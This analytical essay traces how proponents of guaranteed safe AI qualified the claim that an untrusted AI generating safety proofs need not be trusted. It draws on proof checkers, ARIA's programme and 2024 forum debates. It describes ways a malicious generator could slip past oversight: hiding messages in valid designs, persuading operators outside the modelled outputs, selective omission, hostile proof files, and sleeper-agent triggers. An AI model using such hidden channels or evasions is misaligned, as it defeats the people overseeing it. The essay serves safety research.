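# How proponents of guaranteed safe AI qualified the claim that the AI need not be trusted

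## What it means not to trust the AI that writes the proof

Guaranteed safe AI (GS AI) is a family of approaches that aim to give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee, which is a mathematical proof that the system stays within stated limits, or a proved upper bound on the probability that it leaves them. Dalrymple, Skalse and fifteen colleagues, including the machine-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, named the family in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They wanted a stronger assurance than testing provides, because testers can miss failures. They noted that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, but users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release.

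Large AI systems are opaque even to the people who build them, so a safety method that requires a trustworthy AI from the start is of limited use. Part of the appeal of guaranteed safe AI was that proofs seemed to avoid this problem, since a reader can check a proof without knowing anything about its author. Early proponents therefore held that people need not trust the generator, meaning the AI that produces a plan, program, controller, model or proof for checking, because a small program would catch any invalid proof. Proponents and critics have since argued about how far that claim holds.

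### Finding a proof and checking one

Suppose a user wants to know whether they can colour each point in a network red or green so that no line joins two points of the same colour. An ordinary program answers only yes or no, and the user has to trust the answer. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes a program that also outputs a colouring if the answer is yes, or a closed loop with an odd number of lines if the answer is no. Colours must alternate along a loop, so a loop with an odd number of lines would require its starting point to be both red and green, which is impossible. The user can check the loop by hand without knowing how the program found it or why every uncolourable network contains one.

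The extra output is a proof certificate, which is data that lets a simple program, the proof checker, confirm that the answer is correct. In the colouring problem, finding an answer is easy too, but as problems get harder, finding an answer quickly becomes much more difficult than checking one. One standard task is to pair off as many points of a network as possible, pairing only points joined by a line. Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow (2019) report in *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* that a program for this in LEDA, a widely used software library, has 330 lines, and that explaining why it works takes more than twenty pages. The checker for its answers has about thirty lines.

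General mathematical proofs are also easier to check than to find. A formal proof is a list of steps, each of which must follow from axioms or earlier steps by one of a fixed set of rules. Checking it is clerical work, since it only requires comparing each step with the rules. According to the mathematics wiki nLab, substituting one piece of text for another is the only rule of inference in the proof language Metamath, and people have written small Metamath checkers in many programming languages. Finding a proof is harder because no rule specifies which step to try next. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the search to looking for a needle in a haystack, and say the checker is a few hundred lines of human-written code.

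That figure is for the checker alone. In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003) tried to find out how small the trusted base (everything that must be right for a guarantee to hold) could get in a real application. Their application was checking that a program for the Sparc processor never executes an illegal instruction and never accesses memory outside its allotted range. The checker took 803 lines of C, more than half of them for reading the input. The axioms and the definition of safety, including a description of how the processor behaves, took another 1,865 lines. The total was 2,668 lines, compared with the 50,000 to 200,000 trusted lines measured earlier in systems for running Java programs. More than two thirds of what the user had to trust was therefore the statement of the problem, and they warned that "an accurate checker does no good if it checks the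 wrong theorem."

### Soundness against every prover

The property that makes the author of a proof irrelevant is soundness: whatever the checker accepts is true. Its exact form comes from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a checker may put questions to the author before deciding. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, apply that theory to machine-learning models. They call the author a prover, P, and the checker a verifier, V. The verifier is sound with error s if, for every prover P, every question x and every answer y that is wrong for x,

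Pr[V accepts y after questioning P] ≤ s.

The most important words in the definition are "every prover", because they cover P whether or not it is honest and however it was trained. The prover may have unlimited computing power and may have studied the verifier's design, while the verifier has to run quickly. Setting s to zero gives the ordinary case of a checker that reads a finished proof and uses no randomness. Such a checker accepts a proof only if every step follows the rules, so neither a malicious author nor a careless one can get a false statement accepted.

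Interactive schemes allow a small positive s because the verifier picks its questions at random, and a dishonest prover may happen to get questions it can answer. The user can make this as unlikely as desired by running the exchange k times with fresh random questions and accepting only if every run succeeds, which reduces the error to s to the power k. If s is one half, twenty runs reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to less than one in a million.

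Soundness limits only false acceptances, so a verifier that rejects everything is perfectly sound but useless. The definition therefore also requires completeness, which means that some honest prover can always convince the verifier of a correct answer. Whether a particular AI is such a prover is an empirical question, and Amit and colleagues measure it separately, as the share of questions on which a model both answers and convinces the verifier. If that share is β, the model answers correctly at least a fraction β − s of the time. A bad model can therefore waste its user's time by failing to prove things, but it cannot get a wrong answer accepted beyond the margin s.

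### From faulty programs to hostile ones

Checking an answer without trusting its source is an old practice. McConnell and colleagues trace it to al-Khwarizmi, whose book on algebra described a partial check on multiplication. In software, the practice was a response to bugs. An early version of LEDA, a library of algorithms, included a test for whether a network can be drawn on paper without lines crossing, and it wrongly rejected some networks that can. Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, who led the project, took up certificates, which are evidence that an answer is correct, around 1995 and had the library's algorithms rewritten to supply them.

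They thought the checkers were so simple that anyone could see they were correct. This was false for the pairing problem. Abdulaziz and colleagues recount that when researchers later tried to verify that thirty-line checker formally, they found that it never tested whether the lines in the proposed pairing belonged to the network. Its programmers had assumed they did. A buggy program would probably never have exploited this gap by accident, but an adversary who read the code could have done so deliberately. This is why a checker needs to be more than short when the source may be hostile rather than merely faulty.

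In the 1990s, computer security researchers developed proof-carrying code, which lets a system run a program without trusting whoever wrote it. Necula and Lee's *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* considered an operating system that has to run machine code from an untrusted source. The system publishes a safety policy, the source sends code with a formal proof that it obeys the policy, and the system checks the proof before running the code. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* worked out the technique in more detail in 1997. A digital signature would tell the system who wrote the code, but even trusted people make mistakes or turn malicious. With a proof, the system doesn't need to know who wrote the code. If somebody alters the code or the proof on the way, the check will usually fail, and if it still succeeds, the altered code is safe too. According to Necula, the recipient still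 has to trust the implementation of a simple checking algorithm and the soundness of its own safety policy.

GS AI proponents had in mind the same arrangement, with an AI in the stranger's place. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding document of a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), takes its notion of a proof certificate directly from the work on certifying algorithms. The purpose is to have black-box AI systems do the hard work of searching for proofs without lowering confidence in the results.

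### A tank, a pump and a schedule

Proof-carrying code concerns what happens inside a computer. GS AI is also meant for the physical world, where a proof must refer to more than the computer. Suppose a town's water tank holds 100 cubic metres and now contains 60. A pump adds 12 cubic metres an hour when it is on. An AI proposes a schedule that sets the pump on or off for each of the next 24 hours, and attaches a proof that the tank never overflows.

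The proof has to be about something, and that something is the world model, a mathematical description of how the AI's output affects the environment. Here one line will do. If V is the volume at the start of an hour, the volume at the end is

V + 12u − d,

where u is 1 if the pump is on and 0 if it is off, and d is what the town draws. Engineers do not know d in advance, but from past records they put it between 4 and 9 cubic metres in any hour, at a steady rate within the hour, for as long as the tank has water in it. The model attaches no probabilities to the values in that range. It simply admits all of them, and a proof has to hold for every one. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this treatment for things too complicated to predict, human behaviour above all.

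The next component is the safety specification, a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. In this example, it says that the volume is at most 100 at every moment of the 24 hours. Nobody could write this down as a condition on the AI without a world model, because overflowing is an effect of the schedule the AI outputs. A requirement on the schedule itself, such as having 24 entries, needs no world model.

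The remaining component is the verifier, which establishes, exactly or within a bound, that the output meets the specification relative to the world model. In this example it is a proof checker, and the certificate is a list of 25 numbers, each a ceiling on the volume at the start or end of an hour. The checker tests that

- the opening ceiling is at least 60;
- each later ceiling is at least the one before it, plus 12 if the pump is on, minus 4;
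- no ceiling is below 0 or above 100.

The 4 is there because overflow is most likely when demand is low. If the list passes, the volume in the model starts within its first ceiling and stays within each later one, so it never exceeds 100 during the day. A schedule that opens with five hours of pumping has ceilings of 68, 76, 84, 92 and 100, which just pass. A sixth hour in a row would need a ceiling of 108, so no list can pass for that schedule, whoever writes it.

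As with networks, the AI has the harder task. It might search for the pump schedule with the lowest electricity bill, choosing from almost 17 million possible on/off schedules for a day with one pump, or about 10 to the power 72 with ten. The checker does only a couple of dozen additions per tank. For most real systems no certificate this simple is available, and Dalrymple and colleagues also accept weaker guarantees, such as a proved upper limit on the probability that the system breaks the specification.

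### Two claims in one sentence

"The AI need not be trusted" can mean two things, and the tank shows them coming apart.

The narrow claim is that a valid proof is valid whoever wrote it. This is a theorem if the checker is correct. If such a checker accepts the list of ceilings, then no pattern of demand between 4 and 9 makes the tank in the model overflow under that schedule, whether the list came from a water engineer, a random number generator or an AI trained to flood the town.

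The broad claim is that the whole arrangement is safe whoever the generator is. It concerns the town and everyone else the AI might affect, and a good deal has to hold besides the validity of the proof:

- The specification has to be right. Leaving the pump off all day provably prevents overflow. It also empties the tank in under seven hours if demand is high, and nobody wrote down that the town needs water.
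- The world model has to be sound, in the sense that the real behaviour lies within what the model allows. If a factory closes and demand drops to 2 cubic metres an hour, five hours of pumping bring the volume to 110, and the tank overflows under a schedule with a flawless proof.
- The checker has to be sound as a running program, on its actual hardware, and not merely on paper.
- The generator's choice among valid answers has to be harmless. Many schedules pass, and the AI picks one, which could be the most expensive or could spell out a short message in its pattern of ons and offs.
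- The generator must have no other channel out. A proof about the schedule covers the schedule. It has no bearing on an email to the pump operator or a break-in at the water company.

Dalrymple and colleagues show how to bound the effect of errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe over n steps stays safe with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If the chance of error is one in a thousand per hour, the tank stays safe for a day with probability at least 97.6 per cent. For a year, this lower bound falls below 0.02 per cent. The true probability could be higher, but a bound that low gives no reassurance.

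The other four conditions matter even in pure mathematics, where there is no physical world to model. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, with a small core, the kernel, that checks them. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones, and classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. A Lean file can contain code that runs while the computer is preparing the proof for checking, so a hostile "proof" can take over the machine before the kernel has checked any of it. Bugs in the kernel itself are a smaller worry. Carneiro, in *Lean4Lean* (2024), describes soundness bugs as rare, though they tend to involve errors the developer didn't think of and so didn't test for. He proposes adding a second, independently programmed checker.

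Lean's developers therefore built Comparator, a separate tool for checking untrusted proofs. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package registry, Comparator prepares the submitted file inside a sandbox, which restricts the file's access to the rest of the computer. It then checks that the submission proves the same statement as a trusted copy, that it uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. The guarantee holds only if, among other conditions, the sandbox is secure, the kernel is correct, and the user has not opened the submitted file beforehand.

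Even then, a valid answer can be useless if the challenge leaves a blank for the solver to fill in. The page gives the example of someone who wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is true, and who asks for a statement and a proof that the hypothesis is equivalent to it. The expected answer is "true" or "false", but a solver can fill in the Riemann hypothesis itself, prove in one line that it is equivalent to itself, and pass every check. For challenges with this kind of blank, the page requires an additional verifier, possibly a human, to look at what the solver put in.

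## How the claim was first made, 2023 to July 2024

Both the narrow and the broad claim were published before the approach was named guaranteed safe AI. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro, who worked at Beneficial AI Research, proposed that people keep control of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by running it only in forms that provably meet human requirements. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds humans at most intellectual work. They called their text a manifesto and subtitled it "the only path to controllable AGI".

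### Proofs from a hostile superintelligence

The manifesto assumes that some AGIs will be hostile. Much safety research in 2023 aimed at alignment, which means training an AI to behave as people want. Tegmark and Omohundro thought this valuable but insufficient, partly because anyone can alter a freely available model for harmful ends. Their example was Chaos-GPT, an open model that an anonymous hacker had given the goal of destroying humanity. They wanted defences that would hold against an AI trying to get past them.

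Mathematical proof seemed to be such a defence. They wrote that people can require even an inscrutable AI to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends, and can check the proofs "independent of the alignment status of the AGIs which generated them." This is the narrow claim, and it holds for any sound proof checker.

Tegmark and Omohundro also make a stronger claim, that no amount of intelligence would let a system prove something false or "do what is provably impossible." The part about falsehoods restates soundness, but the part about impossibility concerns actions, and a proof that an action is impossible is always a proof about some description of the world. In the water-tank example, an AI aiming to cause a flood could do so without contradicting the proof, just by getting a factory to close so that the town drew less water than the model allows for.

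Tegmark and Omohundro needed a powerful AI because the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length. If finding a proof of length n takes 2^n attempts, finding one twice as long takes 2^(2n). Splitting the longer proof into two halves reduces this to 2^n + 2^n, but only if the prover can find where to split it. For n = 20, that is about two million attempts instead of a trillion. Human experts had verified a small operating system kernel, seL4, with what Tegmark and Omohundro called gargantuan effort. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to do such work quickly and at scale, and pointed to a program from Meta that had proved 82.6 per cent of a collection of Metamath theorems in 2022.

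People have less to understand if the AI does the searching, but the list of questions at the end of the manifesto contains two different answers about how much less. To the objection that nobody could understand proofs about systems as complicated as language models, Tegmark and Omohundro replied that people need to understand only the specifications and the proof verifier. In the next answer, they left out the specifications. A powerful AI finds the proof, a few hundred lines of human-written code check it, and humans "merely need to understand the simple verifier code." They had in mind a Metamath checker of 300 lines of Python. Both answers are narrow claims, and the second is fine if the only question is whether a proof is valid. But a user who also wants to know what has been proved must read the specification, which can be longer than the verifier, as it was for Appel and colleagues'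 Sparc checker.

The manifesto divides the work into four steps: discovering the algorithms and knowledge that a task needs, writing the specification, writing code to meet it, and proving that the code does so. AI may write the code and the proof, but not the checker. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted humans to keep control of the specification too, with AGI helping them make it complete. The narrow claim gives no protection if that help is flawed, because a checker compares a proof with a specification and does not test whether the specification is complete. If the AI fails to mention an inconvenient requirement, the specification can lack it even though every later proof is valid.

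They relied on hardware to support the broad claim. Chips would run a program only if it came with a proof that it complies with agreed rules, so a malicious user could not simply skip the check. They worked through a case in which terrorists use an AGI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. In their plan, the design AI would produce only designs that it could prove safe, data-centre chips would run only certified AI programs, and the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof before operating.

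Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that an organisation that wants an AGI never to escape should make containment a formal requirement, like never lying, and run only systems proven to meet it. They also suggested chips that work only in certain places, and chips that stop unless an authority keeps sending them digital tokens.

All this fits the AI that people finally deploy better than the AI that discovers the algorithms. They expected most deployed systems to be ordinary verified code, because the inner workings of neural networks are too messy to verify easily, but they expected neural networks to find the algorithms and help write the code and the proofs. They did not explain what the unverified network would run on while it did this work if powerful chips ran only programs that come with proofs. Perhaps it could come with a weaker proof, for instance that it never accesses memory outside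 its allotted range, the kind of property that proof-carrying code established in the 1990s.

They came closest to the problem when they considered an AI that turns its own knowledge into readable code. They noted that doing this well may take AGI-level ability, so the method might become dependable only after someone has built AGI, which some researchers think is too late. Their alternative was to have a separate AI with full access to the network write the code, but that AI would also be an unverified generator.

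The argument that no other path exists uses Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Tegmark and Omohundro reasoned that even the largest computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful malicious AGI may well find it. This works for a program with a complete formal description, since one could in principle prove any true safety property by checking every state. The argument establishes that a system is unsafe if no proof of its safety is possible. The broad claim needs the converse, that a system with a proof is safe, and this follows only if the formal description matches the machine and its surroundings.

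They granted that a system might also be safe without anyone having written down the proof, but replied that people would then have to judge its safety from evidence, which an adversary can fabricate. This is a better argument for proofs than the one from Gödel, but an adversary could equally fabricate the evidence that a world model is accurate.

The manifesto lists much of what the converse requires as unsolved. Tegmark and Omohundro asked researchers to bound the error in treating physical devices as computations, to prove that a device detects every physically possible attack, and to find ways to rely on sensors when someone may have altered a camera's video. They acknowledged that the security of the whole system depends on the hardware that checks the proofs, and that an adversary with enough energy could probably destroy any hardware. Although the narrow claim was established mathematics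 in 2023, the broad claim depended on a long programme of research that had barely begun.

### Black-box search in ARIA's programme thesis

The thesis for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, first published in February 2024, is more careful about proofs from untrusted AI. Dalrymple wrote that he would like black-box AI to do the hard work of searching for proofs, "without compromising confidence that the proofs are correct." This narrow claim covers the correctness of the proofs, but not the AI itself or what happens when somebody acts on a proof.

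This wording is from version 1.1, which opens by summarising what had changed since February in response to feedback: ARIA would start work on applications earlier, and was still considering how to organise the machine-learning part. Neither point concerns proof search, so the sentence was very probably already in version 1.0.

Dalrymple also set a stricter standard for the checker than the manifesto, which described a program short enough for people to understand. He wanted the checker itself to be formally verified, which would catch gaps like the one researchers found in LEDA's thirty-line checker. AI systems would connect to it and revise their work until it passed, using error messages or counterexamples from failed proofs. Unlimited retries do not weaken soundness, because a sound checker accepts no false statement however many attempts are made. Retries are more worrying if the specification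 has a gap, because repeated attempts make the AI more likely to find it.

The proofs were to establish a bound of the form

for every C in I, Pr(the system behaves unsafely when it starts from C) ≤ p,

where C is a condition in which the AI system might begin its work, I is the family of all plausible conditions, and p is an agreed limit. As an example of a specification, Dalrymple required that the probability of the AI controller harming someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing be below one in ten thousand.

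The controller appears in these conditions, but the prover, the AI that searches for the proof, does not. "The AI need not be trusted" was therefore a claim about two AIs. People need not trust the controller because its behaviour has a proved bound for every starting condition in I, and they need not trust the prover's proofs because a program checks them, and the check is sound for every possible prover. The scheme had no theorem about anything a prover might do besides submit proofs.

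Dalrymple did not assume that a checker would make every AI in his plan harmless. He described the gatekeeper as a workflow that uses AI in several roles, each starting from a copy of a frontier model, one of the most capable general models of the day. In his diagram, the copies that help people write world models and specifications have their "scale limited to roughly human-level", while the side with the proof search and the system to be certified is labelled "potentially strongly superhuman". He also wanted teams of humans to audit the mathematical models, because the whole certification depends on them, and to review every change to a model or specification.

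This difference in treatment makes sense because a checker can reject an invalid proof from a superhuman AI, but no program can confirm that a model of the electricity grid omits nothing important. People therefore have to be able to follow what the AI proposes. The thesis thus contains an early limit on the claim, although Dalrymple did not present it as one. An AI should stay near human level unless its work can be checked mechanically, in which case it may be arbitrarily powerful.

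He made the broad claim when describing what the programme might lead to. He hoped to show that a gatekeeper could be a "viable, universal solution" for many valuable uses of AI. In his most ambitious scenario, which he labelled aspirational, the world uses frontier AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees, and within fifteen years this makes it safe to unleash superhuman agents. He planned the actual demonstration for at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid. His plan also included a secure environment for the machine-learning work and monitoring of deployed systems.

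The claim was less qualified in ARIA's publicity. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) introduced the gatekeeper as an AI that keeps other AI agents within agreed limits, "thus acting as a safety guarantee for the AI model or system." This applied the guarantee to the AI itself, whereas the thesis applied it to a system's behaviour under a modelled family of conditions. The announcement also described the gatekeeper as a single AI, while Dalrymple had described several AI components, a checker and a good deal of human review. ARIA's *Backed by £59m, this programme aims to develop the safety standards* gives the programme's budget, which was large for work that, by Dalrymple's account, most people considered impossible or impracticable.

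At least one early reader welcomed the thesis as a way around the difficulty of understanding neural networks. *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture*, an Alignment Forum post whose title uses Dalrymple's online name, announced the thesis's publication. The writer doubted that researchers would ever understand large language models well enough or stop users from tricking them, and saw the plan as the most credible alternative to "scaled transformers", the type of network behind chatbots. The thesis still uses such networks, since its AI components all start from frontier models, but it appealed to someone with these doubts because it offers an alternative to trusting them.

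### A definition without a box

The position paper that named the field grew out of a workshop in Berkeley on 19 April 2024. The research organisation FAR.AI, in *Guaranteed Safe AI Workshop* (2024), described the participants as leading AI scientists who had converged on the approach independently. Some of them already knew one another's work, though. The 2023 manifesto thanks Dalrymple for helpful discussions, and both of its writers are among the position paper's seventeen authors.

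Dalrymple and colleagues posted the paper on 10 May, three weeks after the workshop, and revised it on 17 May and 8 July. The public submission history doesn't list the changes, but the two May files are the same size, 1,679 kilobytes, so the first revision was probably slight. The May abstract already names the three core components of the July definition. The July text is firm evidence of what the proponents held by then, but weaker evidence that they had worded every passage on containment the same way in May.

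Under the definition, a guaranteed safe AI system has a quantitative safety guarantee, which a world model, a safety specification and a verifier together produce. The verifier supplies a certificate that "the AI satisfies the safety specification relative to the world model." The last five words state the guarantee's main condition, which was missing from the manifesto's talk of provable impossibility. Read literally, the definition makes a narrow claim that does not depend on the AI's motives or on who found the proof.

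Dalrymple and colleagues wrote about what these approaches *aim* to produce. The name "guaranteed safe AI" can be read more broadly, as can their argument that the approach is necessary and the main alternatives are inadequate, which keeps much of the manifesto's "only path" claim. But an approach can be necessary for safety without being enough to ensure it.

They also state that the approach is agnostic about how the core AI was made and which boxing methods are used. Boxing, or containment, means restricting the channels through which an AI can affect people or computers. The statement could mean that the guarantee is equally good for any AI in any box or in none, which would be the broad claim. It could also mean that the approach leaves those choices to whoever builds the system, in which case it would imply nothing about whether an AI without a box is safe.

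The modest reading fits the rest of the paper better. The overview diagram carries the label "containment" twice, which would be odd if containment were irrelevant. The paper describes boxing as a limit on an AI's channels to the outside world, and guaranteed safe AI as a gate made of formal verification. A box restricts how an AI can act, whatever it is trying to do, but even a very narrow channel can carry a harmful plan. The gate addresses this by examining each output and letting it through only with a proof. Because the gate checks only what passes through it, the comparison makes sense only if some kind of box closes the other routes.

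A footnote on proof search repeats the shorter of the manifesto's two answers, that an AI can find the proof and humans need to understand only the verifier's code. This is the narrow claim again, and it correctly explains how people can know that a proof is valid. It would conflict with the definition if it were meant to explain how they can know that a system is safe, because the definition makes every certificate relative to a specification and a world model, which somebody also has to understand.

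In the same part of the paper, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the AI searching for proofs could interact only with a theorem prover, the software in which it builds and tests formal proofs. This would limit its scope for power-seeking, meaning attempts to gain resources or influence that would help with almost any goal. Since a sound checker already rejects false proofs, the restriction guards against generator risk, the risk from what the AI might do besides submitting them. The proponents had therefore recognised this risk and suggested a way to contain it by July 2024 at the latest.

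How much the measure would achieve depends on details that the suggestion leaves open. An AI trained only on formal statements and error messages might not know that there are any people to influence. But the thesis had proposed using frontier models to search for proofs, and those models have already learned a great deal about people. Theorem provers do not fully isolate an AI either, since Lean can run code from a submitted file. The results also have to leave the box to be useful. If the AI has also designed the controller that its proof is about, people will deploy the one it chose from all the controllers that could have passed.

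The formal definition of a guarantee does not require any of this containment. An appendix to the paper restates the definition as a tuple, an ordered list of components, none of which represents a box or a restricted channel. The monitoring and backup systems that Dalrymple and colleagues recommend for deployment are also additions to the guarantee.

Its guarantee might then be worth very little, because the world model can leave out some of the AI's outputs. In the water-tank example the AI's only output is the schedule, and the term 12u assumes that the pump runs as scheduled. Suppose the AI can also send email, and persuades the operator to run the pump by hand. The proof is still valid, but the pump no longer follows the schedule. The engineers could add the emails to the model, but would then have to describe how an operator responds to persuasion. If they followed the paper's advice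 for human behaviour and allowed for anything the operator might do, that would include leaving the pump on all day, and no schedule would pass. Cutting off the AI's email is much easier, and makes the original one-line model reasonable again. The guarantee can therefore depend on containment in practice even if the definition omits it, through an unstated assumption that the AI has no outputs except those in the model.

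## The first objections about a malicious generator, 2024

Dalrymple conceded in May 2024 that a generator can use its verified output for things that no proof covers, even if a box closes every other channel. He did so in a discussion under the position paper's announcement on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical research on AI safety.

When Joar Skalse announced the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues on 17 May 2024, he wrote that its strategy could rule out deceptive alignment without anyone having to work out how the AI functions internally. A deceptively aligned AI behaves well in training so that it can pursue other aims later. Skalse also thought that a theorem-proving AI could be very powerful without having dangerous capabilities. His claim about deceptive alignment is reasonable for an AI whose actions a proof covers, since its motives hardly matter if none of its possible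 actions breaks a good specification. The claim is less reasonable for the AI that designs those actions, because that AI chooses among the many outcomes the specification permits.

### A message inside a valid design

Joe Collman, the most persistent critic in the discussion, doubted that anyone could write a safety specification that was both sufficient and achievable. He gave influence on people's minds as a hard case, asking what rule would let an AI radically change his ideas but not drive him insane.

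Dalrymple proposed avoiding the problem. Until somebody solves the full problem of giving AI human values, he wrote, very capable systems (level 4 or higher on a risk scale devised by the AI company Anthropic) should influence minds only by achieving goals that people agreed on in advance. This rules out general-purpose chatbots at that level, but he thought the world could have enormous economic growth without them. One of his examples, in a reply that the forum collects under *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, was an AI that builds robots to install solar panels. The robots would not harm animals or irreversibly affect existing structures, and would talk to people only through a highly structured script.

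He then pointed out a weakness in his own plan. A "truly malicious general-purpose system in the box" could encode harmful messages in irrelevant details of its engineering designs, and then prove that the designs meet the safety specification.

Suppose that in the water-tank example, 1,024 pump schedules pass the check on a given day and cost the same. By choosing one of them, the AI can convey log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, which is enough for two letters of the alphabet. Over a year of daily schedules, that makes 730 letters, or a long paragraph of instructions. The checker would accept every schedule, because each one is a valid way to run the pumps. The design of a bridge or a computer chip leaves far more details open than a pump schedule does, so a single design could carry a much longer message.

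### Penalising complexity and biased choice

Dalrymple expected that training could reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He proposed fine-tuning the generator with the objective of a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, a method that Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2021. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an AI for finding the answer with the highest score, and if a thousand answers tie, it doesn't matter to the training which one the AI picks. The GFlowNet objective instead teaches the AI to sample answers in proportion to their scores:

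P(x) = R(x) / Σ R(y),

where R(x) is the score of answer x and the sum runs over all possible answers y.

Dalrymple did not give a scoring formula, but a simple one achieves both effects he wanted. Let a design x score R(x) = 0 if it fails verification and 2^(−L) if it passes, where L is the length in bits of its shortest description. Each extra bit of description then halves a design's probability, so any particular design with 20 bits of needless decoration is about a million times less likely than the plain version. Passing designs with equally long descriptions are equally likely, so the AI is not allowed to favour those that spell something. In the tank example, each of the 1,024 schedules would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of being chosen, regardless of any message it might encode.

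This describes a generator that has learned the objective perfectly. Real training achieves this only approximately, and a malicious AI might sample fairly during training and stop once people were using its designs. Dalrymple evidently saw the difficulty, because he wrote that he would like to fund a "sleeper-agents-style experiment" on the question by the end of 2025. The name refers to *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024, and standard safety training did not remove this behavior.

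Dalrymple didn't describe his version of the experiment. The obvious way to run it would be to teach a model to hide messages in verified designs when it sees a trigger, fine-tune it with the GFlowNet objective, and test whether the messages survive. As of December 2026 there seems to be no public sign that anyone has done this, so his expectation that the penalty would be enough is still a guess.

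### Collman's answers

Dalrymple's restriction on mental influence did not reassure Collman, who read it as a promise that a malicious superintelligence could manipulate people only indirectly. He wanted more from something with "guaranteed safe" in its name. He added that hidden messages were just one way such a system could do great harm, and asked what assurance people would have, if they had a process that prevented such messages, that there were no other ways.

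This objection succeeds against the May proposal. Dalrymple had named one route and suggested a remedy for it, but that is no evidence about the routes he hadn't named. A complete list of routes would answer the objection, but nobody had one, and it is hard to see how anyone could make one for an AI that is better than people at finding loopholes.

Collman next argued that an AI can manipulate by strategically leaving things out. The half of Dalrymple's penalty that targets complexity makes omission more likely, because leaving something out usually shortens a description. If two otherwise identical designs for a pumping station pass, and one includes a note that the seals need replacing every year, the formula above favours the one without the note. The half that targets biased choice handles omission better, since an AI that samples fairly cannot select its omissions to suit a plan. Collman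 wasn't sure whether Dalrymple meant the penalty to work this way, and thought that if he did, the argument was still hand-waving.

How much omission matters also depends on what the AI is allowed to output. A schedule of 24 on/off settings has no room for a warning that the AI could omit. Omission is a much greater risk in a design with documentation that engineers will rely on. Dalrymple's structured scripts would help by restricting the output, though they would also exclude some useful explanation.

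Collman accepted that manipulating people indirectly without adding much complexity is probably very hard, but he expected systems at Anthropic's level 4 to be able to do many very hard things. He was sceptical of any argument that reducing some simple quantity must make an AI safer. He thought an extreme reduction might work, but expected that the AI would then do nothing useful.

He also thought such penalties would remove helpful behaviour along with harmful behaviour. He argued that an AI able to help in ways people hadn't considered cannot also be prevented from producing harmful output, because allowing such help seems to allow harmful output too. He made a similar point about another of Dalrymple's safeguards, which would penalise an AI for fixing more facts about the future than its task requires. No specification captures everything people care about, he argued, so they want some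 facts it doesn't mention to be very likely.

This may be the most important of his objections, since it applies even if the training works perfectly. Making the generator choose at random among valid answers prevents it from choosing maliciously, but also from choosing sensibly. People therefore need a more complete specification when they leave the generator less freedom. The tank specification, for example, doesn't require any water to be left for the town. A well-meaning AI might keep the tank full anyway, but a fair sampler will sometimes drain it.

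Finally, Collman objected that an experiment doesn't fit the label "guaranteed safe" and would be "more of a 'We haven't yet found a way in which this is unsafe'". He was right, and Dalrymple and colleagues had themselves argued for proofs because testers can miss failures. In Dalrymple's defence, he had claimed only an acceptable risk from hidden messages, not a guarantee against them. But his case for using a possibly malicious generator then rested partly on the kind of evidence that the approach was supposed to improve on.

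### From a penalty to a limit in bits

A proved limit on what the generator can convey would be a better answer than a test. Dalrymple sketched such a limit in October 2024, in a discussion of the post *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* on the forum LessWrong. The post suggested using simple, provably safe code to restrict the output of an unsafe driving AI. One commenter objected that such a guard would need to understand every encoding an AI might use. Another said the guard would have to limit the total number of bits it couldn't account for.

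The post's writer partly disagreed, arguing that a hidden message is useful only if somebody outside can detect and interpret it, and that the guard should then be able to detect it too. This argument works for a message in plain English but fails if the recipient shares a secret with the sender, as another copy of the same AI might, because a well-encrypted message looks random to everyone else.

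Dalrymple replied that he was thinking about the problem. He began with the case where only one answer is acceptable, which leaves no room for a hidden message. Proponents returned to this case in 2025. Most real problems, however, have many acceptable answers that lead to different behaviour. For these he wanted to limit hidden messages to a very low rate of information, and suggested that two bits a day might be tolerable.

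Where the number of acceptable answers is too large to limit directly, he again turned to GFlowNets. This time he hoped to measure how far the AI's choices depart from a neutral standard, a kind of average of all correct behaviours. The measure, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

D = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x) / Q(x)),

where P(x) is the probability that the AI chooses answer x and Q(x) is its probability under the neutral standard. If Q gives the 1,024 pump schedules equal chances, an AI that always sends the same one has a divergence of 10 bits. One that picks at random from half of them has a divergence of 1 bit, and a perfectly fair sampler has none. The AI would have to draw its random numbers from a certified source, so that it couldn't pass off a deliberate choice as chance. Dalrymple said that he hadn't worked out all the details, and that he hoped for either a proved bound on D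 or a statistical estimate with known reliability.

Limiting information is a better reply to Collman than the one Dalrymple gave in May, because the limit applies to every message, including kinds that nobody has thought of, whatever the AI's motives. But it covers only what the AI conveys through its choice of output. An AI could escape through a flaw in the box without hiding anything in a schedule, and a typical valid design can be harmful if the world model is wrong.

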